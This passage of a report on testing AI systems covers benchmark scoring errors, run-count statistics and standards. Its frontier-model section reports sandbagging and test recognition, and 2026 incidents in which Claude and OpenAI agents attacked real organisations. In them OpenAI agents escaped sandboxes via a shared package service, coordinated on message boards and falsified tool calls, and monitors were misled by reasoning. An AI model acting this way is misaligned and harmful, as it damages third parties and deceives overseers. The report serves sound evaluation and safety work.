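The error inflated the scores and changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third after the correction, so a company choosing a model from the original table could have picked the wrong one. But its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to mean much, and the corrected results don't clearly separate the top two models either.

A few simple tests of the scoring program can catch this kind of fault. An agent that does nothing should fail, the reference solution should pass, and scoring a run twice should give the same result. Chen wrote eight such checks and tried them on scoring programs with planted faults. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that could be told apart from a correct program. Chen designed these faults, so the checks may do worse on unfamiliar ones, and the method did not transfer to a second benchmark.

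Other scoring problems may come from a benchmark's own records. Chen cites an audit by Gao and Zhou of 300 completed runs on a related benchmark, τ³-bench. In 24 of them, the score did not match the recorded actions.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Even with a correct scoring program, a team has to decide whether a new version scored lower because it is worse or because of chance. Suppose the old leave agent succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 85%. If the team runs each version 50 times, the new one will score at least as high as the old one about a quarter of the time.

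Statistical regression testing treats this as a comparison of two rates. The team first chooses a significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With the common choices of 5% and 80%, the number of runs for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

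The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual results vary. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small drops take many runs to detect. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 runs of each version. Even with 680 runs of each, the team would miss a real five-point drop one time in five.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is often untrue for agents. If the team makes 68 attempts at each of ten tasks, the 680 runs give a good estimate for those ten tasks, but not for other requests employees might make. Chen's 4,320 runs covered only 30 tasks. Allowing for this, Chen gives a 95% range of 18.8 to 38.8 points for the overall drop in success. If every run had been independent, the margin would have been about 1.4 points either way instead of 10. A team that wants to know how its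 agent handles new requests should therefore add tasks before adding repeats.

### Methods that need fewer runs

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. That is roughly right if the team already knows that the old version succeeds 90% of the time. If the team has to measure both versions, it needs a little over 200 runs of each. For a complex agent that costs $5 to $15 per run, one regression check with 100 runs for each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

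AgentAssay replaces the usual pass or fail with three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. It also uses sequential testing, a method developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the team stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the team wants to know whether the new agent's success rate is still 90% or has dropped to 80%. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each run:

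- A success is slightly more likely at 90%, so the team multiplies the ratio by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89.
- A failure is twice as likely at 80%, so the team multiplies the ratio by 0.20/0.10, or 2.
- If the ratio reaches 18, the team concludes that the agent has got worse. If it falls to about 0.105, the team concludes that it hasn't.

Testing can stop after 20 successes in a row, and each failure raises the number of successes required by about six. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would need 50 to 60 runs on average, about half the fixed number. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%. Savings that large are most likely when the agent almost always succeeds or has become much worse, because borderline cases take more runs. The method works only if the success rate stays the same throughout the test, so a model update during the test would invalidate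 the result.

AgentAssay can also compare how the agents behave. It reduces each trajectory to a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint, that reflects features such as which tools the agent used. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the old and new fingerprints differ. Bhardwaj reports that this had 86% power to detect changes in cases where pass/fail results had none. But a change in behaviour isn't always a regression. If the new leave agent skips an unnecessary calendar search, its fingerprint changes even though the agent has improved. Somebody has to look at the trajectories to tell whether a change made the agent better or worse.

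Teams save the most by running some checks on recorded trajectories, which requires no new runs. A team could search last month's records for every request the agent filed without checking the balance. Like recorded drives from a self-driving car, these records can't show what a new version would have done.

Bhardwaj tested these methods on five models and three scenarios, in 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. The agents were therefore much simpler than the $5 to $15 ones in the cost example. The savings may differ for agents that work for hours and behave less predictably.

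### Automating tests of the code around the model

Teams can avoid the randomness by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns fixed answers. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines stand-ins with recorded trajectories and automatic checks. For the leave agent, the stand-in might always request 3 to 5 May, and the test would check that exactly those dates reach the calendar. The test gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it relies on the stand-in's answers resembling the real model's. It also can't show whether the real model would choose the right dates. The paper's evaluation was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how many faults the method finds.

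Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a tool that generates tests for the code that handles a model's output. A language model writes the tests, using guidance about the data format each part of the agent expects, and can look up relevant definitions in the code. In two hours per project, the tool increased test coverage of this code by an average of 26 percentage points.

The researchers then tried HarnessTester on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. Its tests exposed 43 of them, compared with two for the best general-purpose tools and 15 for a version of HarnessTester without the extra guidance. Running it on all 250 cost about $78, or $1.80 per bug found. Still, it missed 83% of the bugs even though the researchers had told it which functions or classes to test.

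On newer versions of the agents, it found 88 previously unknown bugs, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The program was supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before saving a record of the agent's actions, but it missed any secret stored in a list inside another list. A user could have watched the agent complete the task correctly without noticing that the saved file contained a password.

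HarnessTester's tests can be wrong. In the experiment with past bugs, seven of the 50 apparent discoveries were false alarms. One test left out a required part of a command and would pass only if the agent's code handled the omission, although nothing in the code indicated that it would. The researchers had to inspect the apparent discoveries by hand to tell false alarms from real bugs.

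## Frontier model tests: environments that look fake and environments that were real

Before releasing their most capable models, often called frontier models, developers test them for dangerous abilities and for bad conduct, such as attacking a computer system without permission. They can't wait for these to appear in real use, so they stage situations that could reveal them. A test might put an agent in an invented company, with invented colleagues and emails, and record what it does when it finds a password.

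The test result is useful only if the model would behave the same way in a real company. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. In 2025 the main worry was that models recognised fake environments and behaved better in them. In 2026 some models broke into real computer systems that their written reasoning described as part of a simulation.

### What a recognised test can show

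*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but similar behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment with evolving digital organisms, researchers tried to remove those that replicated too quickly, but they measured replication rates only during certain periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time.

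In one of the paper's examples, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it never writes deliberately insecure code. Beforehand, the company thinks it equally likely that the assistant is sound, and never does this, or faulty, and does it in 1% of tasks. A faulty assistant would pass all the tests with a probability of:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

After a clean result, the chance that the assistant is faulty is therefore only about 1 in 23,000. But this assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a faulty assistant recognises 90% of the tests and writes secure code in all of those. Only the other 100 tests can then catch it:

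0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so the chance that it is faulty is 0.37 / (0.37 + 1) ≈ 27%

If it recognises every test, it always passes, and the chance stays at 50% however many tests the company runs.

Kovařík and colleagues also treat testing as a game. The evaluator tests one copy of a model and, if that copy behaves, releases a second. A faulty model succeeds only if it passes the test and then misbehaves after release. If it can't distinguish the test from real use, it must misbehave with the same probability *p* in both. It then passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and misbehaves in use with probability *p*, so it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. A model that can distinguish them succeeds every time. Evaluators therefore have good reason to make tests hard to recognise, and to state in their argument for release how likely they think the model is to recognise the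 test.

The numbers are only illustrations, and few models behave like a player with one fixed aim. In an early real example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had to answer biology questions after reading that a high score would prevent its release. In its reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, a tactic called sandbagging. It then decided that the situation looked like a test of ethics and submitted correct answers. Someone who saw only those answers would have concluded that the model had answered honestly throughout.

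### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is the share of test runs in which the chain of thought mentions being tested. A second model can search thousands of runs for this. The measured share is probably too low, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour.

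Testers can also stop a run partway and ask the model whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic found that a general question about what was going on often produced a different answer from a direct question about the real internet.

The third method examines the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each step. One tool translates these into a paragraph of ordinary language, and another measures how much they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word, such as "probably". Either may reveal a doubt that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. However, the first tool's paragraphs sometimes contain invented details, and the second tool gives only a score for a single word. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

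None of these measures shows whether recognising a test changes what the model does. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't can mislead, because crude scenarios may be both easier to recognise and easier to pass. A better experiment is to rerun the same scenario with only the clues that it is a test changed, or with the model's internal activity linked to tests suppressed.

Developers publish some of these results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. A month later, Anthropic did not report full results for one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because of the model's evaluation awareness. Its early 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6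 reported a moderate effect on behaviour.

Leaving out a score that nobody can interpret is reasonable, but readers then learn less about the model's conduct than they would have from a good or bad score. A moderate effect is easier to interpret, because it suggests that the scores are still informative and that readers should expect somewhat worse behaviour in use.

### More realistic scenarios and tests built from real usage

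One response is to remove the clues that a situation is fake. Anthropic uses an automated auditor to test how models behave. The auditor is a language model that invents a situation, plays the people in it and makes up the results of the tested model's actions. It has to build a world that a well-behaved model would take for real, which is difficult partly because the messages it writes for the human characters can read like a language model's writing.

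OpenAI researchers described another approach in late 2025. They took past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, replaced each original answer with one from a new model, and checked the new answers for misbehaviour such as deceiving the user. Models identified these conversations as tests less often than they did invented scenarios, which makes sense, since everything before the new answer had really happened.

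Tests built from real usage, like recorded drives from a self-driving car, don't show what would have happened if the system had acted differently. For an agent, developers have to simulate the websites and files it would have used next, and the simulation may again contain clues that it is fake. Past conversations also contain few examples of the dangerous situations that developers most want to test.

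### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), explains that the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompts said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

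Anthropic found the break-ins only because OpenAI had just disclosed one of its own, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed them either. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to state that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape", because the test environments were already open to the outside.

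In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious. Besides the open connection, each environment had a feature that helped lead the agent outside.

| Model | Feature of the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The invented target had nearly the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company, in four runs |
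| Claude Mythos 5 | A document told staff to install a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Looked for the target elsewhere and broke into another organisation's system |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Tried to give up eight times, then broke into an unrelated machine |

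In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' conduct. It reasoned that the models had acted on a false statement in their instructions, and that realistic-looking targets are normal in such exercises. In September it revised this explanation, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that the setting was real and had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

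Anthropic used all three measurement methods on Mythos 5. In its written reasoning, the model clearly described new evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address whether it was real in the rest. But when Anthropic showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems.

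Anthropic paused the run at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. For about a fifth of the actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, there was an internal signal that the environment was real, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence.

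The gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias. The separate copies had to answer a direct question, and they had not read the prompt that denied any internet access. A model that trusts its instructions has some reason to interpret the evidence differently. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the run partway through with altered clues. Signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet about 45% of the runs went ahead whether or not those signs were present. The model abandoned the original plan only when a line of output stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

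The problem was different with Opus 4.7. When asked about its target, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. Adding more signs that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of runs that touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

The research model ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped much later when it recognised a real company's name. That outcome, described in the July report, looked encouraging but was probably lucky. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the name, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when new instructions offered a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it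 in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

### OpenAI's sandbox and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got past the controls on their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report explains that each sandbox could reach an internal service that stored software packages and fetched new ones from the internet, because agents need to install packages to do ordinary programming work. Many sandboxes used the same login for this service, which linked sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. The agents found ways to leave each other messages on the service, and previously unknown flaws in its software gave them a way out of their sandboxes.

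The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents rarely gave up, and those allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

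The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well over the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models sometimes obtained the right flag by another route. OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag, so it would have counted those attempts as successes.

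OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop it. In early July the agents crashed the package service by overloading it. The security team blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. The managers handling the incident hadn't grasped the importance of the message board, and by the next day the agents had a new one. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

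### What METR found in August

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

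OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check for whether an agent used the specified weakness. They spent days looking for ways to fool that check and hoped to find details of it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags at the start and received the same score.

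In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. METR saw only small trials of this. It is still a serious problem for testers, because transcripts are often the only evidence of how an agent reached its answer. Sharing answers also makes the statistics less reliable, because 50 agents that copied one flag from a message board provide little more information than one agent.

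METR's evidence has gaps. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the research model, and covered events only up to 13 July. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long to read, so the team used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. These copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR says it took out nothing else important to the conclusions. METR's general account of how the agents cooperated is therefore more reliable than its exact counts.

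OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards for these tests to measure everything the models could do. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer. The test was therefore a poor guide to how the product would behave, though it was never meant to measure that. OpenAI also calculates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

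### How the two companies changed their tests

Most of the changes concern things a tester can check before a run begins. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to:

- confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision;
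- make sure that the task has a solution;
- state which systems the agent may use, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access");
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it goes out of bounds.

The third item follows from the July incidents. An instruction still applies when the environment is misconfigured, whereas an agent that finds a description to be false has to work out what else might be false. Giving the instruction only once may not be enough, though. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted systems into the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%.

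An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews records after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI's agents, however, often wrote openly that they were attacking an outside company, so their reasoning was some of the best evidence available. Testers would do well to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

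After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, but both have since resumed. In its own tests, a new monitor checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI has begun moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. It also requires monitoring of reasoning in all tests where its more capable models use tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

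### Realism against isolation

These measures make tests safer, but some also make them less like real use. An agent that works for a customer installs packages, looks things up and logs in to websites. Connecting real services to a test could give the agent a way out, as OpenAI's package service did, while removing them could reveal that the environment is a test. An explicit list of permitted systems prevents accidents, but a test with such a list doesn't show what an agent would do for a customer who forgot to write one.

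The conflict is less severe for tests of ability. To test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness, testers can put real software in a sealed environment. It matters little whether the model recognises the exercise, unless it deliberately does badly. Tests of conduct are harder to seal off, because testers need to see what the model does when it could hurt someone.

A convincing simulation might solve this by giving the agent simulated victims that seem real. Anthropic tried this after the incidents, using its automated auditor to build new versions of the incidents. The first scenario was a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no solution inside the permitted area. The second was a task that agents could finish only by probing or crossing a sandbox boundary, and the third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

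| Share of runs | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The simulations were useful for comparing models. They singled out Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying real incident, and newer models did better in the first two scenarios. In the third, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, so the scenario could at least detect a badly trained model. But that scenario used notes from other agents on a message board, whereas the real attack grew out of days of live cooperation among hundreds of agents. The zero attack rates in the scenario are therefore weak evidence about an event on that scale.

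The percentages are harder to interpret as forecasts, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. A more basic problem is that in every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. A model that harms simulated people because it has correctly identified them as simulated might leave real people alone, but it might also mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in the original test.

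More realism can reduce the first uncertainty, since a model that finds no clues has less reason to think the environment is fake, but it can't remove the second. In the July incidents, two models were on the real internet and still decided that it was a simulation. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that they were staged, and the research model noticed a reply that seemed too fast to be real. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this, because models spend much of it in simulated environments and may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

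Anthropic also replayed records of the real incidents with other models, without connecting them to real systems. Each model received the record up to a harmful decision and took one further turn. On the Mythos 5 record, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. On the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back. A simulation that gave each model one overall score would have hidden that difference. But each replay starts after hours of another model's decisions, so it doesn't show what the tested model would have done from the start.

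Better simulation therefore meets both demands only in part. It is good enough for comparing models, repeating known failures and checking whether a fix has worked, but it can't establish how often a model will cause harm in real use. Developers can make this limitation matter less by requiring the same conduct in simulated and real environments. If an agent must stay within its permitted systems whether or not they are real, then leaving them in a simulation is a failure, and testers don't have to work out whether the model believed the environment was real. This requires clear limits, because the agent is supposed to attack the target in a capture-the-flag exercise.

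Some questions will still require testing on the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its cybersecurity tests, and reported in August 2026 that the model had taken unauthorised actions during the test. Anthropic's rules from that month made a sandbox without internet access the default, but allowed tests of unreleased models with internet access case by case, depending on whether monitors could reliably stop a run that went beyond its permitted limits.

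## Attempts to write a standard test procedure

Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own test rules after things went wrong. Other organisations have tried to write procedures, from a Google checklist to a European law, that any team could follow before problems occur. These procedures differ mainly in how much they leave the tester to decide.

### Google's checklist of 28 tests

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests based on experience with Google's systems. There are seven each for the data, the model, the programs that train and run it, and the monitoring of live use. Each test is a statement for the team to check, such as "Training is reproducible".

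A team earns half a point for checking a statement by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if software checks it regularly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so extra data tests can't make up for missing monitoring. A team with 5 points for data, 4 for the model, 4 for the programs and half a point for monitoring scores 0.5, which Breck and colleagues take as a warning that reliability may have serious holes.

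One of the monitoring tests checks whether the system prepares its inputs the same way in training and in live use. Suppose one program shrinks the car park pictures for training and a faster one shrinks them in live use. The model may then receive slightly different pictures from the same camera. The team records some live inputs, runs them through both programs and checks that the results are identical. Breck and colleagues found that this kind of error had caused problems for many Google teams, yet few had implemented the test.

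The scoring is more lenient than it looks. A team can score above 3, which counts as appropriate for mission-critical systems, by automating four of the seven tests in each group. That team could skip the comparison of inputs and the check on how well the model works for important groups of users. The checklist also sets no thresholds, so each team decides what "model quality is sufficient" means. Teams that worked only with images or sound felt that many of the data tests didn't apply to them.

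### The ISO/IEC documents

ISO publishes standards on computing jointly with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their first guide to testing AI systems was *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020). It covers black-box methods for AI in general, white-box methods for neural networks, and test environments.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, complained that the guide doesn't tell readers what to do. For example, it describes adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an input to make a model fail, but gives no method for testing whether a system withstands them. It also suggests testing for bias with a bias-free test set, but doesn't explain how to obtain one. The institute offers its own guidelines, so it has an interest in how the two compare, but its examples support the complaint. ISO/IEC closed a review of the guide in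 March 2026 and still lists it as published.

A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, applies existing international software testing standards to AI. Its *Overview of testing AI systems* (November 2025) contains both requirements and guidance. Testers first identify risks, then use them to choose tests. The final draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote lists the options, including tests specific to data and models, and measures of test coverage. It ends with an example risk assessment.

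For the car park, a tester might list the risk that drivers go to occupied bays at night, judge how likely and harmful that is, and choose a test on labelled pictures taken at night. The tester still has to decide what error rate is acceptable, because no standard written for every kind of AI could specify one.

Other parts of the series are less advanced:

| Part | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
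|---|---|---|
| 3 | Verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods | Second final draft, February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave | Approved project, April 2025 |
| 8 | Generative AI systems that turn text into text | Working group draft, 2026 |

ISO/IEC sent the first final draft of part 3 back to the committee in October 2025. The second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, was not yet a published standard in August 2026. At that time, ISO/IEC's *Red teaming* was an approved project with no published text. Singapore announced its proposal for part 8 in April 2026, according to InDiplomacy (2026). The draft of part 8, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, covers how to run tests and how to interpret and document the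 results. Many product teams now build such systems, but part 8 is still only a working group's draft.

### Guidance from NIST

NIST has published voluntary guidance at two levels. The more general is its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline that NIST intends to develop and submit to the ISO/IEC process. NIST wrote that such a standard "can only provide a framework and toolkit", because the field is changing too fast for a standard to specify technical details.

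The outline separates terms that developers often mix up. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits a particular use. The car park model might pass verification with 97% accuracy on pictures that match its specification, then fail validation at the site that is busy after dark. Testing, in NIST's sense, is one way to do either check, and requires a repeatable procedure and a measurable result. Interviews with users can also supply evidence, but they aren't tests in this sense.

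NIST also proposes that evaluators document what they couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are and how long the results are likely to stay valid. That would help a buyer, since a developer's accuracy figure often comes with none of this information. In 2026 NIST was still turning the outline into a full text, according to Dunietz's slides in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*.

NIST's narrower documents are more useful to testers. The January 2026 draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the aim, run it, and analyse and report the results. In February NIST published statistical methods for estimating how uncertain a benchmark score is, and demonstrated them on 22 language models.

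In July NIST went further and began a programme to test models itself. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it would grade them on exclusive data. The exclusive data has the same purpose as the withheld test set in the US military's manual. The first tasks are for models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

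In August NIST took the opposite approach with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessment. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". An organisation using the framework first states what it wants to achieve, then decides what to measure and how.

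A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomed starting with the objectives. In the commentator's experience, an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. This order should help, but a team can still fill in a form about its objectives without much thought.

Comments on that draft closed in October. On 24 November NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. "Uplift" usually means how much a system adds to what people can do without it.

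An international network of government AI institutes has also agreed on some practices. But its July 2026 document (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or red teaming. It leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other guides, including NIST's. Governments have found it easier to agree on how to run an existing test than on which test to run or what the result means.

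### Singapore's pilot

Singapore tried putting testers and developers together before writing a standard. In 2025 its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI in their products or operations with 16 specialist testing companies. Each pair had to identify the risks that mattered for one application, then design and run tests for them. The applications came from several industries, including health care and finance.

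The organisers drew four lessons. Teams should spend time deciding which risks matter in their setting. They shouldn't expect to find suitable test data, and will need people and language models to create realistic and difficult cases. Testers should examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Language models can act as judges, but people need to design the models' instructions carefully and check the grades.

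The third lesson amounts to grey-box testing. The team with the leave assistant, for example, could record which handbook passage the search program found, without needing the supplier's permission.

The organisations volunteered for the pilot, which had no comparison group that tested without a specialist. The pilot is therefore better evidence about what makes testing hard than about how much outside testers improve it. Its lessons are more credible, but less surprising, because they closely match what product teams said in interviews.

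### The EU's legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires testing of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must test it before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds that are set in advance and fit the system's intended purpose. Test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and keep signed test reports.

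A company with a model that ranks job applicants might decide before testing that the model must find at least 90% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would interview, with a difference of no more than three percentage points between men and women. The Act doesn't set either number, but it does stop the company from seeing a score of 84% and then deciding that 80% was enough, which is tempting for any team that sets its threshold after testing.

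A company can also test in a regulatory sandbox, a legal scheme in which a public authority supervises development and testing for a limited time under an agreed plan. The tests can involve real users and real data. Companies that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, though they remain liable for any damage they cause.

Outside such a scheme, companies can test many high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. They must submit a plan to the national authority, and in many cases they can go ahead if it doesn't reply within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for another six. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

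These rules protect people much better than Uber's road tests did. They also affect the results, because applicants who agree to a trial may differ from those who refuse. A recruiter who knows that every decision is reversible may follow the system's advice more readily than usual or check it less. A successful trial is still better evidence than a score on stored applications, but the system still needs monitoring after release, which the Act requires.

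The law leaves technical detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The standards bodies fell behind schedule, which left companies with duties but without the detailed guidance meant to accompany them. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates of December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

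### Voluntary testing in the United States

In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures or when companies would start using the framework. The administration later refused to release key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

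Testers may have good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret, since a published test can help attackers or let developers prepare for it. But outsiders can't judge a procedure they haven't seen, and other testers can't adopt it.

Under a separate set of voluntary commitments, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors before those standards exist (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

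### An independent black-box test, step by step

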